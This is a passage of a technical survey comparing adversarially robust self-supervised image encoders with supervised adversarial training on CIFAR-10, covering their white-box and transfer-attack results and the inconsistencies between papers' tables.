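AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the standard safeguard against overestimating robustness. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it still works against gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

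White-box results for self-supervised encoders show signs of stuck attacks. Wahed and colleagues tested SwAV, an ordinary self-supervised method based on clustering, with four attacks that limit something other than the perturbation's largest single change. Accuracy was 35.5% under all four, although two of the budgets were much larger than the others. In the same table, a hardened encoder's accuracy rises from 75.00% to 75.45% when the budget on the perturbation's Euclidean length doubles. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

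The same doubt applies to RoCL's apparent strength against kinds of attack it didn't train on, which Kim and colleagues present as one of its main advantages. At a Euclidean budget of 0.25, AT keeps 72.3% accuracy and RoCL with a clean-trained head keeps 66.4%. At 0.5, AT keeps 59.3% and RoCL 63.8%. Doubling the budget thus lowers AT's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by less than 3, which could mean that RoCL is more robust or that PGD works badly on it.

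In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on RoCL and found that PGD had overstated its robustness to the usual 8/255 perturbations. RoCL's accuracy was 39.54% under PGD but 28.38% under AutoAttack. AT, with its last layer retrained on clean images for the comparison, went from 44.40% to 42.22%, so its lead over RoCL grew from about 5 percentage points to 14.

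### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), a method similar to RoCL and developed at about the same time. ACL differs mainly in how it handles batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its average and spread. These statistics differ a good deal between clean and attacked images, so a single set shared by both fits neither well.

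ACL therefore keeps two sets of batch-normalisation parameters in one network and shares all the other weights. It makes two clean views of each image and a perturbed copy of each view. The network uses one set for the clean pair and the other for the perturbed pair. The training loss is the sum of the contrastive losses on the two pairs.

An ACL encoder is robust only when used with its adversarial set. With a head trained on clean images, the clean set gives 91.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.20% under PGD, while the adversarial set gives 79.76% and 30.31%. Training the head on attacked images raises accuracy under PGD to 44.22% with the adversarial set, but only to 0.28% with the clean set.

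Jiang and colleagues also pre-trained the network with ACL and then fine-tuned all of it on labelled data with the TRADES loss. Accuracy under PGD was 52.82% after pre-training with two sets and 40.10% with a single set. Starting from random weights gave 49.36%, so pre-training with a single set was worse than no pre-training.

### Clusters in place of classes

Wahed and colleagues' training method, SwARo, uses clusters to steer instance-wise attacks towards other classes. The clusters are useful only once the features are meaningful, so SwARo uses plain instance-wise attacks for the first 100 epochs and steered ones after that.

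SwARo, which steers the attack, was less robust than RoCL to PGD at 8/255. It scored 37.33% against RoCL's 40.27% with a clean-trained head, and 41.58% against 47.69% with robust linear evaluation. Its clean accuracy was higher than RoCL's, by 3.7 points with the first head and 6.5 points with the second. When Wahed and colleagues raised the share of batches in which SwARo steers the attack from 10% to 90%, clean accuracy rose from 84.1% to 89.1% and accuracy under PGD fell from 39.6% to 36.0%. Steering seems to trade robustness for clean accuracy. One possible reason is that steering weakens the attack used in training, at least when the clusters don't match the classes.

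Fan and colleagues use clusters as substitute labels. Their method, AdvCL, clusters the training images using a separate encoder trained on ImageNet with SimCLR. It then adds an ordinary adversarial training loss to the contrastive loss, with each image's cluster as its label. This uses no human labels, but it does bring in information from a much larger set of images than the training set.

AdvCL also adds two views. RoCL and ACL perturb a random crop, which may show only a small part of the image, but a real attacker perturbs the whole image. AdvCL's third view is therefore an attacked copy of the original image, without any augmentation. The fourth view keeps only the image's high-frequency content, meaning fine detail such as edges and texture.

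Most of AdvCL's gain in robustness comes from attacking the whole image. In Fan and colleagues' tests with a classification head trained on clean images, versions that perturbed crops reached 42.1% to 43.5% accuracy under PGD. Perturbing the whole image raised accuracy to 50.19%, and adding the high-frequency view raised it only to 50.45%. Leaving out the cluster labels lowered that final score to 48.89%.

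### Hardening an existing encoder

RoCL, ACL and AdvCL all learn to represent images and to resist attacks at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, split the job in two. Their method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder, f₁, with no attacks. It then freezes f₁ and trains a second encoder, f₂, to reproduce its features while resisting attacks:

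$$\mathcal{L} = d\big(f_2(x), f_1(x)\big) + 2\, d\big(f_2(x^{\mathrm{adv}}), f_2(x)\big)$$

Here d is a distance that shrinks as the cosine similarity of two feature vectors grows. The attack produces x^adv by taking five PGD steps that push f₂'s features for the image as far as possible from f₁'s. The first term of the loss keeps the features useful, and the second keeps them stable. TRADES has the same structure but uses labels in the first term and class probabilities in the second.

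Splitting the training into two stages also saves much computation. Self-supervised learning may need ten times as many passes through the data as supervised learning, and a multi-step attack may make each pass seven times as slow. Doing both at once therefore multiplies the computation by 70, compared with only about 17 when they are done one after the other. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DeACL took 0.45 GPU-days, ACL 2.65, RoCL 3.18 and AdvCL 12.6.

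DeACL's second stage can start from any trained encoder, which makes the method practical for large models. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) uses DeACL to make large pre-trained encoders more robust for this reason, and because the method isn't tied to a particular task.

The next table compares the methods under the evaluation that Fan and colleagues set up and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later followed. The evaluation uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and every head was trained only on clean images.

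| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% |
| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% |

(Zhang, Zhang and colleagues print 23.38% for RoCL under AutoAttack. Their other CIFAR-10 figures for it are identical to Fan and colleagues', so this is probably a misprint.)

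PGD makes the newer, label-free methods look much more robust than they are, so a comparison with AT that relies on PGD alone is biased in their favour. AdvCL leads AT by 6 points under PGD but by a third of a point under AutoAttack, and DeACL's lead shrinks from nearly 10 points to 3. AT itself loses only 2 points between the two tests.

### Changing the augmentation

In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023), Luo, Wang and Wang argue that strong augmentation is the main reason encoders adversarially trained without labels lag behind supervised adversarial training (AT). Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation because heavily cropped and recoloured pictures of two different cats can look alike, which draws images of the same class together in feature space. AT needs only small shifts and horizontal flips because the labels already identify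 which images belong together.

According to Luo and colleagues, strong augmentation harms robustness in two ways. It makes the training images unlike the test images, so robustness learned on the training images carries over poorly to the test images. By one statistical measure, the mismatch is six times as large as with AT's augmentation. Strong augmentation can also make images from different classes almost identical, for example when two crops are both entirely black. With AT's augmentation, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. Because 16/255 is twice the perturbation budget, no pair of permitted perturbations can make the two images identical. With contrastive augmentation, the smallest difference between images from different classes is close to zero.

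Weakening the augmentation by a fixed amount helps only a little. Halving its strength raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79%, still below AT's 46.23%. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, therefore starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during training. Over 1,000 epochs, the strength falls by a twentieth of its initial value every 50 epochs. A crop may keep as little as 10% of the image at the start, but crops cover nearly all of it by the end. The adversarial loss starts with the same weight as the clean loss and ends with several times as much. DynACL reached 45.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

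An extended version, DynACL++, adds a short final stage that clusters the images using the network's clean features, treats the clusters as classes and fine-tunes the encoder on them for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss. This brought accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.46%.

Other experiments support the claim that strong augmentation harms robustness. When Kim and colleagues trained TRADES with RoCL's augmentations, its accuracy under PGD fell from 48.01% to 42.71%, so the harm isn't limited to training without labels. DeACL's second stage uses weak augmentation. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues switched it to strong augmentation, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 6.93%.

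Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) disagree in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*. They started from DeACL and found that it overfits. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 kept 75.6% accuracy under attack on training images but only 56.6% on test images. More varied training data is a common way to reduce overfitting, so their method, DAQ-SDP, brings back strong augmentation.

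DAQ-SDP feeds the network four kinds of image: weakly and strongly augmented, each with and without an attack. As in ACL, each kind has its own set of batch-normalisation parameters, and only the set for weakly augmented, attacked images remains after training. The frozen SimCLR encoder supplies target features for all four. After 60 epochs, DAQ-SDP also perturbs the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, so that the final solution doesn't depend on very exact weights.

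On CIFAR-100, adding the strongly augmented images raised the ResNet-34's accuracy under PGD from 30.68% to 31.56% with shared batch normalisation and to 32.11% with separate batch normalisation. The full method reached 33.09%. These results are compatible with the collapse in DeACL, because DeACL replaced the weakly augmented images with strongly augmented ones, while DAQ-SDP trains on both. Strong augmentation appears to be harmful mainly when the encoder is not trained on attacked images that resemble the test images.

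The benefit also depends on the size of the network. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, DAQ-SDP improved on DeACL by 1.2 points with a ResNet-34 (49.22%) and 1.3 points with a ResNet-50 (49.49%). With a ResNet-18 it scored 45.12%, slightly below DeACL's 45.31%. Zhang, Tang and Cao think the smallest network lacks the capacity to learn from the extra variety.

### How much of the gap remains

Luo and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison with AT because they include three ways of adding a classifier. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the first two columns, the encoder is frozen and only the head is trained with labels. In the last column, the whole network is retrained on adversarial examples generated using labels.

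| Starting point | Head trained on clean images | Head trained on attacked images | Whole network retrained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 42.54% | 49.97% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |

With a frozen encoder, DynACL++ closes the gap to AT on this benchmark, scoring 0.2 points higher with one head and about 1 point higher with the other.

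But the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Luo and colleagues' AT model scores 46.23% with a clean-trained head, and Fan and colleagues' scores 42.22%. Luo and colleagues used carefully tuned training settings from an earlier study, and that tuning raises the score by more than the difference between DeACL and DynACL++. AdvCL scores 42.57% in both papers' tables, which puts it narrowly ahead of AT in Fan and colleagues' table and nearly 4 points behind in Luo and colleagues'. Luo and colleagues found that AdvCL drops to 37.46% without the encoder trained on ImageNet, about the same as ACL.

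An encoder that matches AT may still be less robust than TRADES, which beat AT by 3.5 points under PGD in Kim and colleagues' table. None of the AutoAttack comparisons above includes a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, and the tests of DAQ-SDP on larger networks have no supervised baseline.

The gap also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100, AT scores 23.27% under AutoAttack and DynACL++ scores 20.05%. On STL-10, DynACL++ is well ahead, with 47.21% against 29.21% for AT. STL-10 has just 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and self-supervised learning is meant for this situation. DynACL++ has a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 when labels are scarce. With labels for 1% of the training images, a model that started from DynACL++ and then went through semi-supervised adversarial training reached 46.95% under AutoAttack.

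*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger improvement. The method combines ordinary self-supervised learning on augmented views with a second objective that trains the encoder to give the unaugmented image and its attacked copy the same features. The weight on this second objective grows steadily during training, because otherwise the encoder collapses early to a trivial solution. On CIFAR-10, 3SAT beats the best supervised ResNet-18 cited in the paper by 11.25 points under AutoAttack, which puts 3SAT's accuracy at about 66.8%.

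The direction of this result makes sense, since AdvCL also gained most from attacking the unaugmented image, but the figure isn't comparable with the frozen-encoder results above. Fang and colleagues report 50.60% for the previous best method, a DynACL variant called DynACL-AIR, while Zhang, Tang and Cao measured 45.17% for it with a ResNet-18 and a frozen encoder. The higher number is close to what DynACL reaches when the whole network is retrained on labelled attacks, so it probably comes from that procedure. If 3SAT's own figure does too, it shows how good a starting point the encoder is for retraining more than how robust the encoder is before labels are used.

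### Other explanations for the gap

Besides strong augmentation, false negatives may also make contrastive encoders less robust. These are images of the same class that the loss treats as negatives and pushes apart. In a CIFAR-10 batch of 512 images, about 100 of each view's 1,022 negatives belong to its own class. Pushing them away works against the compact, well-separated classes that a robust classifier needs. Zhang, Tang and Cao cite a 2023 study by Gupta and colleagues that made contrastive encoders more robust by removing false negatives.

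Adding a contrastive term with negatives to DeACL's second stage, where the encoder learns to resist attacks, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 34.18%. Negatives in the first stage did no visible harm. Encoders hardened from SimCLR and MoCo v2, which use negatives, reached 45.31% and 46.29%, while those hardened from three methods without negatives reached between 41.31% and 44.14%. False negatives may therefore matter mostly in the second stage.

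Fan and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to tell individual images apart, but the final task is to tell classes apart, and being robust at the first task doesn't guarantee being robust at the second. The final stage of DynACL++ addresses this mismatch. Applied to plain ACL, without the augmentation schedule, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 43.24%, closing almost two thirds of the gap to AT. The mismatch therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. But the final stage also trains on weakly augmented images, which may account for some of the gain.

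The last explanation is that the head has only been trained on clean images. Such a linear classifier may rely heavily on features that are informative but easy to perturb, even when the encoder offers more stable ones. Training the head on adversarial images raised accuracy under PGD by 7 points for RoCL in Kim and colleagues' experiments and by 14 points for ACL in Jiang and colleagues'. The gains are smaller in Luo and colleagues' AutoAttack results, at 3.3 points for ACL and 0.8 for AT, which narrows the gap between them from 8.6 points to 6.1. The head's training therefore explains less than a third of the gap, and the rest comes from the encoder. Retraining the encoder itself on labelled adversarial images puts ACL half a point ahead of AT.

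## Contrastive against supervised adversarial training under transferred attacks

Under white-box attacks, the best encoders made robust without labels roughly match AT. Three papers have compared such encoders with AT and TRADES under transferred attacks. Kim and colleagues tested RoCL, Wahed and colleagues tested SwARo, and Wang, Lin and colleagues tested UPAT, a close relative of RoCL, in *Unsupervised Perturbation based Self-Supervised Adversarial Training*. All three papers used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, and each reports an advantage for its own method. But their figures conflict. Adversarial examples made on a TRADES model leave an AT model with 77% accuracy in one paper and 42% in another.

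### How to read a transfer table

A transfer table usually has one row per target and one column per source, and each entry is the target's accuracy on adversarial examples made on that source. The drop from a target's clean accuracy shows how much damage the attack did. Comparing the accuracy each target has left is simplest, but it favours whichever target was more accurate to begin with. If one model falls from 90% to 75% and another from 80% to 70%, the first is still more accurate, even though it lost 15 points and the second lost 10.

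The drop in accuracy is biased in the opposite direction, against more accurate models. A more accurate model classifies some difficult images correctly by a small margin, and these are the first it misclassifies under attack. A less accurate model misclassifies them even without an attack, so they don't add to its drop. The cleanest remedy is to test only on images that every model classifies correctly, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did on ImageNet. None of the three papers here does that, so it is best to look at both the remaining accuracy and the drop. If the two measures favor different targets, we can't tell from the table which target is better.

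An attacker can choose the source model, so a target model is only as safe as it is against the source whose attacks work best. An average over sources can hide large differences, such as the 22-point gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained sources in Mądry and colleagues' experiment.

Many transfer tests use only attacks made on ordinarily trained models, which hardly affect hardened targets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning* (2024), which adds a representation-learning objective to supervised methods such as TRADES, makes its transferred examples on a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. *RobustBlack* (2024) first tests nine transfer attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and all the single-source attacks use an ordinarily trained WideResNet. Such tests represent an attacker who has only ordinary models, but they are poorly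 suited to ranking hardened models because the differences between targets are likely to be small.

A transfer table can also be checked for errors. Any example made on another model within the budget is one that a white-box attacker could have chosen too. If A stands for accuracy, then

$$A_{\text{worst case}}(\epsilon) \;\le\; A_{\text{transfer}}(\epsilon) \;\lesssim\; A_{\text{clean}}$$

where the worst case is the accuracy under a perfect white-box attack. The second inequality is only approximate, since a perturbation occasionally corrects a mistake, but a hardened source should not raise a target's accuracy by several points. Worst-case accuracy also can't rise when the budget grows, and in practice accuracy under a transferred attack nearly always falls.

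When a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box attack at the same budget, the target may be masking its gradients, or the white-box attack may have been too weak, with too few steps or a poorly chosen loss. The two figures may also come from different checkpoints, meaning different saved copies of the weights. Running AutoAttack on the exact checkpoint used in the transfer test would separate these cases. Kim and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues (2018), who showed that many defences appeared robust only because they masked their gradients.

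However, passing this check proves little. At 8/255, RoCL keeps far more accuracy under every transferred attack than under white-box PGD, but Fan and colleagues' AutoAttack results showed that PGD had missed many successful perturbations, a failure the transferred attacks were too weak to reveal.

Unlike white-box attacks, transferred attacks never use the target's gradients, so masking them does not protect the target. But if the source's gradients are masked, the attacker gets poor directions and produces weak adversarial examples, which make every target look robust.

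### RoCL against AT and TRADES

Kim and colleagues made adversarial examples on AT, TRADES and RoCL models and tested each set on the others. For RoCL, they made examples both with PGD through a linear classifier and with the instance-wise attack through the projection head. The table gives their results, with drops calculated from the clean accuracies in their white-box table.

| Source | Target | Clean | 8/255 | Drop | 16/255 | Drop |
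|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | RoCL | 83.71% | 66.76% | 16.95 | 41.97% | 41.74 |
| AT | TRADES | 77.03% | 60.73% | 16.30 | 41.87% | 35.16 |
| TRADES | RoCL | 83.71% | 77.33% | 6.38 | 62.98% | 20.73 |
| TRADES | AT | 81.63% | 77.48% | 4.15 | 63.87% | 17.76 |
| RoCL (PGD) | AT | 81.63% | 69.83% | 11.80 | 48.99% | 32.64 |
| RoCL (PGD) | TRADES | 77.03% | 64.81% | 12.22 | 48.07% | 28.96 |
| RoCL (instance-wise) | AT | 81.63% | 47.25% | 34.38 | 47.42% | 34.21 |
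| RoCL (instance-wise) | TRADES | 77.03% | 46.22% | 30.81 | 45.73% | 31.30 |

The paper's abstract says that RoCL has "significantly improved robustness against the black box" attacks. The body makes a narrower claim, that RoCL is superior to TRADES against AT-made examples and comparable to AT against TRADES-made ones. The claim of superiority rests on one comparison, in which RoCL is 6.0 points more accurate than TRADES on AT-made examples at 8/255. But RoCL was already 6.7 points ahead on clean images. The attack lowered RoCL's accuracy by 16.95 points and TRADES's by 16.30. With 10,000 test images, chance alone could produce a difference of about half a point between two such drops, so the drops are effectively equal.

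RoCL and AT are almost equally accurate on adversarial examples generated from a TRADES model, but RoCL was 2 points more accurate before the attack and so lost 2 points more. This difference in loss is too large to be sampling error in the test images, although retraining either model could change it.

At 16/255, RoCL's lead over TRADES shrinks to 0.1 points, and its accuracy drops 41.7 points from its clean level, compared with 35.2 for TRADES. Under adversarial examples made with TRADES, RoCL does slightly worse than AT, both in accuracy and in the size of the drop. None of the four comparisons shows that RoCL resists transferred attacks better than a supervised model after accounting for its higher clean accuracy.

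At 8/255, RoCL classifies 6 more images in every hundred correctly than TRADES does against adversarial examples made on the AT model, so a user may still prefer it. But this advantage comes from RoCL's higher accuracy in general, and a supervised model with the same clean accuracy might provide it too. Zhang and colleagues' own TRADES models, which used a larger network, had clean accuracies of 84.9% and 88.6%, so the TRADES model's 77.03% here is low for the method.

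RoCL does have one advantage over TRADES, which is that examples made on AT do less damage to it relative to a white-box attack. White-box PGD at 8/255 lowers RoCL's accuracy by 43.4 points and that of TRADES by only 29.0. The AT-made examples do 39% as much damage as the white-box attack to RoCL, and 56% as much to TRADES. This may be because AT's gradients are less well aligned with RoCL's than with those of TRADES. The evidence is thin, because TRADES-made examples show a small difference the other way (15% for RoCL and 11% for AT). If the explanation is right, an attacker could do better against RoCL with a source model more like it.

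Kim and colleagues tested each model only against attacks from the other methods, never against attacks from a separately trained copy of its own kind. Each target therefore faced a different set of sources. AT was a much stronger source than TRADES in this experiment, but the AT target was never tested against an AT source. The table therefore can't be used to rank all three models by their robustness to the worst source.

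The TRADES source looks unusually weak as well. TRADES-made examples lowered the AT model's accuracy by 4 points here, but by 19.5 points at nearly the same budget in a test by Zhang and colleagues. The networks are different sizes and the two TRADES models may have used different values of β, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the attack on the TRADES source was weak, both targets in those two rows look more robust than they are.

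The RoCL target in this experiment had a head trained on clean images. Kim and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 84.11% for a modified version of that target and describe this as a gain of 0.40 points. Subtracting the gain gives 83.71%, which is the clean accuracy of RoCL with the clean-trained head. The transfer test didn't include RoCL with robust linear evaluation, which is the fairer match for AT and TRADES.

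The modification was meant to make RoCL more robust at test time. The classifier averages its output over 30 randomly transformed copies of the image, with different crops and colours. Because RoCL already places such copies close together in feature space, averaging was expected to smooth out the effect of a perturbation. Against adversarial examples made with the AT model, it raised accuracy by 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.43 points at 16/255, which is too little to matter. A white-box attack that averages its gradient over the same random transformations reduced the modified version's accuracy to 33.24% at 8/255.

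### The instance-wise examples

In the RoCL table, AT and TRADES fall below 48% accuracy on instance-wise examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that RoCL is a much stronger source than AT or TRADES when attacked instance-wise. If so, an attacker could build the best available source without labels.

These figures fail two of the checks. The white-box attack left TRADES with 48.01% accuracy at 8/255, and the instance-wise examples left it with 46.22%, so an attack made without access to the TRADES model supposedly lowered its accuracy more than one with full access. Doubling the budget of the instance-wise attack also made almost no difference. AT's accuracy rose from 47.25% to 47.42%, and TRADES's fell by half a point. With ordinary PGD examples from the same RoCL encoder, doubling the budget lowered AT's accuracy by another 21 points.

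The most likely explanation is that augmentation causes most of the damage, although this is an inference. If the perturbation were the cause, a larger one should do more damage. The paper defines the instance-wise attack as starting from a randomly transformed view of an image. In RoCL's training, that view may be a crop covering as little as 8% of the original, with changed colours or in greyscale. If the transfer test used the same views, the AT and TRADES models had to classify heavily distorted images unlike any in their training, and would have made many mistakes even without a perturbation.

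The paper's appendix doesn't specify whether the test images went through these transformations, and the README for Kim and colleagues' code gives commands for training and linear evaluation but not for the transfer test. Augmentation also doesn't fully explain the result, because a perturbation of 16/255 should do at least some extra damage to a distorted image, and here it did none. Both sets of examples may have been given the same budget by mistake. The differences between them are about as large as a second set of random views would produce.

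A useful control would measure AT's accuracy on the transformed images without any perturbation. If that accuracy is already close to 47%, the attack contributed almost nothing. Without this control, the instance-wise figures are not evidence that RoCL is a strong source. The PGD figures are more credible. They fall with the budget, stay above the white-box results, and put RoCL between AT and TRADES in strength.

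### SwARo's table

Wahed and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more label-free encoders, SwARo and ACL. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy at 8/255, then at 16/255.

| Target | Listed clean accuracy | AT source | TRADES source | RoCL source | SwARo source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 81.63% | – | 41.67 / 36.97 | 43.06 / 40.81 | 43.53 / 41.89 |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 82.29 / 80.10 | – | 74.43 / 55.88 | 73.31 / 55.55 |
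| RoCL | 83.71% | 82.03 / 79.11 | 71.39 / 46.09 | – | 61.41 / 28.86 |
| ACL | 80.91% | 80.28 / 77.93 | 69.62 / 45.56 | 63.53 / 32.48 | 63.06 / 33.33 |
| SwARo | 87.38% | 84.99 / 81.80 | 74.38 / 45.40 | 64.27 / 25.61 | – |

Several of these figures can't be right. The AT model scores 41.67% on adversarial examples made on the TRADES model, lower than its listed 44.50% under white-box PGD. The TRADES model scores 82.29% on examples made on the AT model, 5 points above its listed clean accuracy, and is still 3 points above it at twice the budget.

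This is at least partly because Wahed and colleagues took the clean and white-box figures for AT, TRADES and RoCL from Kim and colleagues' paper, but presumably attacked different models. The TRADES model in the transfer test must have had a clean accuracy of about 82% or more, so subtracting its accuracy under attack from the listed clean accuracy of 77.03% would be meaningless.

The AT model has a deeper problem. Doubling the budget lowers its accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, but lowers that of the other targets by 18 to 39 points (leaving aside the examples made on AT itself). Examples made on AT also have little effect on other models. At 8/255 they lower RoCL's accuracy by less than 2 points, about as much as examples from an ordinary, unhardened source lower a hardened target's. Wrong weights or wrongly scaled images could explain both results, because either would make the model misclassify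 many clean images and give an attacker useless gradients. This explanation is speculation, but neither the row nor the column for AT seems usable.

The two papers have six pairs of source and target in common. At 8/255, the targets' accuracies were as follows.

| Source and target | Kim and colleagues | Wahed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AT to TRADES | 60.73% | 82.29% |
| AT to RoCL | 66.76% | 82.03% |
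| TRADES to AT | 77.48% | 41.67% |
| TRADES to RoCL | 77.33% | 71.39% |
| RoCL to AT | 69.83% | 43.06% |
| RoCL to TRADES | 64.81% | 74.43% |

The differences range from 6 to 36 points. The order of the sources also differs between the papers, with attacks from AT damaging RoCL far more than attacks from TRADES in one and far less in the other. Swapping the rows and columns of the SwARo table would make the orders match, but other anomalies would remain, and the SwARo paper's text confirms that the rows are targets.

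Every disagreement is larger than the 0.65-point difference between RoCL's and TRADES's drops under adversarial examples made with AT. Wahed and colleagues report an uncertainty with each figure, usually less than 0.2 points, but it can't include the variation between training runs. In a SwARo run they recorded, clean accuracy went from 85.63% after 800 epochs to 84.43% after 1,000 and 86.55% after 1,200. The uncertainties probably come from repeating the attack on the same models.

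SwARo's claimed advantage also shrinks when measured by the accuracy each model loses under attack. On adversarial examples made with a TRADES model at 8/255, SwARo is 74.38% accurate, compared with 71.39% for RoCL and 69.62% for ACL. But its accuracy fell by 13.0 points, more than RoCL's 12.3 or ACL's 11.3. At 16/255, SwARo is slightly less accurate than both.

Wahed and colleagues also argue that SwARo is a stronger source than RoCL at the smaller budget, since SwARo-made examples reduce RoCL's accuracy to 61.41% and RoCL-made examples reduce SwARo's to 64.27%. But the two targets have different clean accuracies, and SwARo lost slightly more (23.1 points against RoCL's 22.3). Testing both sources on the same target is fairer. At 8/255, SwARo-made examples did more damage than RoCL-made ones by only 1.1 points on TRADES and 0.5 on ACL, so the two sources are about equally strong.

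### Do contrastive encoders share weaknesses?

The part of the SwARo table that doesn't involve AT includes attacks from one label-free encoder on another, which the RoCL table lacks. These figures pass the checks, since they fall as the budget grows and stay well above the white-box results. The next table shows the drops in percentage points at 8/255 and then at 16/255. The clean accuracy of TRADES is unknown, so its drops are measured from the 82.29% it scored on AT-made examples, and the true drops are probably somewhat larger.

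| Target | TRADES source | RoCL source | SwARo source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 12.3 / 37.6 | – | 22.3 / 54.9 |
| ACL | 11.3 / 35.4 | 17.4 / 48.4 | 17.9 / 47.6 |
| SwARo | 13.0 / 42.0 | 23.1 / 61.8 | – |
| TRADES | – | 7.9 / 26.4 | 9.0 / 26.7 |

The three label-free encoders, RoCL, ACL and SwARo, all lose much more accuracy to adversarial examples made on each other than to examples made on TRADES. At 8/255, the loss is almost twice as large for RoCL and SwARo, and about one and a half times as large for ACL. Examples made on RoCL also reduce the accuracy of ACL and SwARo more than twice as much as they reduce that of TRADES. This suggests that encoders adversarially trained without labels share weaknesses.

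There is a less interesting explanation. RoCL and SwARo may simply be stronger sources than TRADES, and TRADES may simply be a more robust target. Each of these would produce part of the pattern without any shared weakness. To rule them out, one would need to know how much damage a TRADES source does to a separately trained TRADES target. Call that drop X. The extra damage within groups, after allowing for the general strength of each source and target, is then

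$$F = D_{\text{RoCL} \to \text{ACL}} + X - D_{\text{RoCL} \to \text{TRADES}} - D_{\text{TRADES} \to \text{ACL}}$$

where D is the drop in accuracy. If attacks crossed between the groups as easily as within them, F would be close to zero. At 8/255, the figures give F = 17.4 + X − 7.9 − 11.3, or X − 1.8. If the TRADES model's true clean accuracy was 2 points higher than assumed, F is X − 3.8.

Nobody measured X in this experiment, but it is unlikely to be that small. Adversarial examples from a separately trained copy lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' AT network by 23 points. F is therefore probably positive, and attacks probably transfer more easily within the groups than between them. The calculation treats percentage points as additive, which is only a rough approximation, and it depends on a single TRADES model.

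Even if F is positive, the absence of labels may not be the cause. RoCL, ACL and SwARo all use SimCLR's strong augmentation, while AT and TRADES normally use small shifts and flips. The three contrastive encoders may therefore share weaknesses because they trained on the same kinds of crops and colour changes. RoCL and SwARo are also similar in how they train. SwARo copies most of RoCL's settings, and uses RoCL's plain instance-wise attack for its first 100 epochs and in a quarter of batches after that. Attacks between them may resemble attacks between two copies of one method. ACL is more independent, and it lost less accuracy to attacks from the other two than they lost to attacks from each other.

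Kim and colleagues trained a version of TRADES with RoCL's augmentations, which could separate the effect of labels from that of augmentation, but they tested it only against white-box attacks. If adversarial examples made with RoCL damaged this model as much as they damage ACL, augmentation would be the likely reason that ACL is more vulnerable to them than ordinary TRADES. If they damaged it no more than ordinary TRADES, the likely reason would be the training objective.

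Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) compared the internal representations of networks trained with supervised learning, self-supervised contrastive learning and supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to choose the positive pairs. They found that adversarial training made the representations more similar across the three objectives. This suggests that attacks should transfer easily between adversarially trained models of different kinds. The RoCL table fits this fairly well, because adversarial examples made on the AT model at 8/255 reduce the accuracy of RoCL and TRADES by about the same amount. But representations can become more similar overall and still differ in the directions that an attack uses, so Ghofrani and colleagues' result doesn't rule out weaknesses specific to contrastive encoders.

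The size of the effect matters more to a defender than its cause. The most damaging credible source for RoCL in either table is SwARo, whose attacks leave it with 61.41% accuracy at 8/255. For TRADES it is AT, in Kim and colleagues' table, whose attacks leave it with 60.73%. The two accuracies are nearly equal, although RoCL's was almost 7 points higher before the attacks. These figures come from different experiments with different checkpoints, so the comparison is rough, but they give no sign that RoCL is safer than TRADES against an attacker who can choose the source model.

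### UPAT and the effect of the head

The best result for label-free training comes from UPAT, which trains its encoder to resist attacks in much the same way as RoCL. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the frozen encoder with an ordinary linear classifier (UPAT-Linear) and with one trained on attacked images (UPAT-AT). They also tested adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a supervised method that trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy.

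They generated the attacks with 20-step PGD on AT and TRADES source models. The table shows accuracy under these attacks, with the drop from the listed clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Target | Clean | AT source, 8/255 | TRADES source, 8/255 | AT source, 16/255 | TRADES source, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
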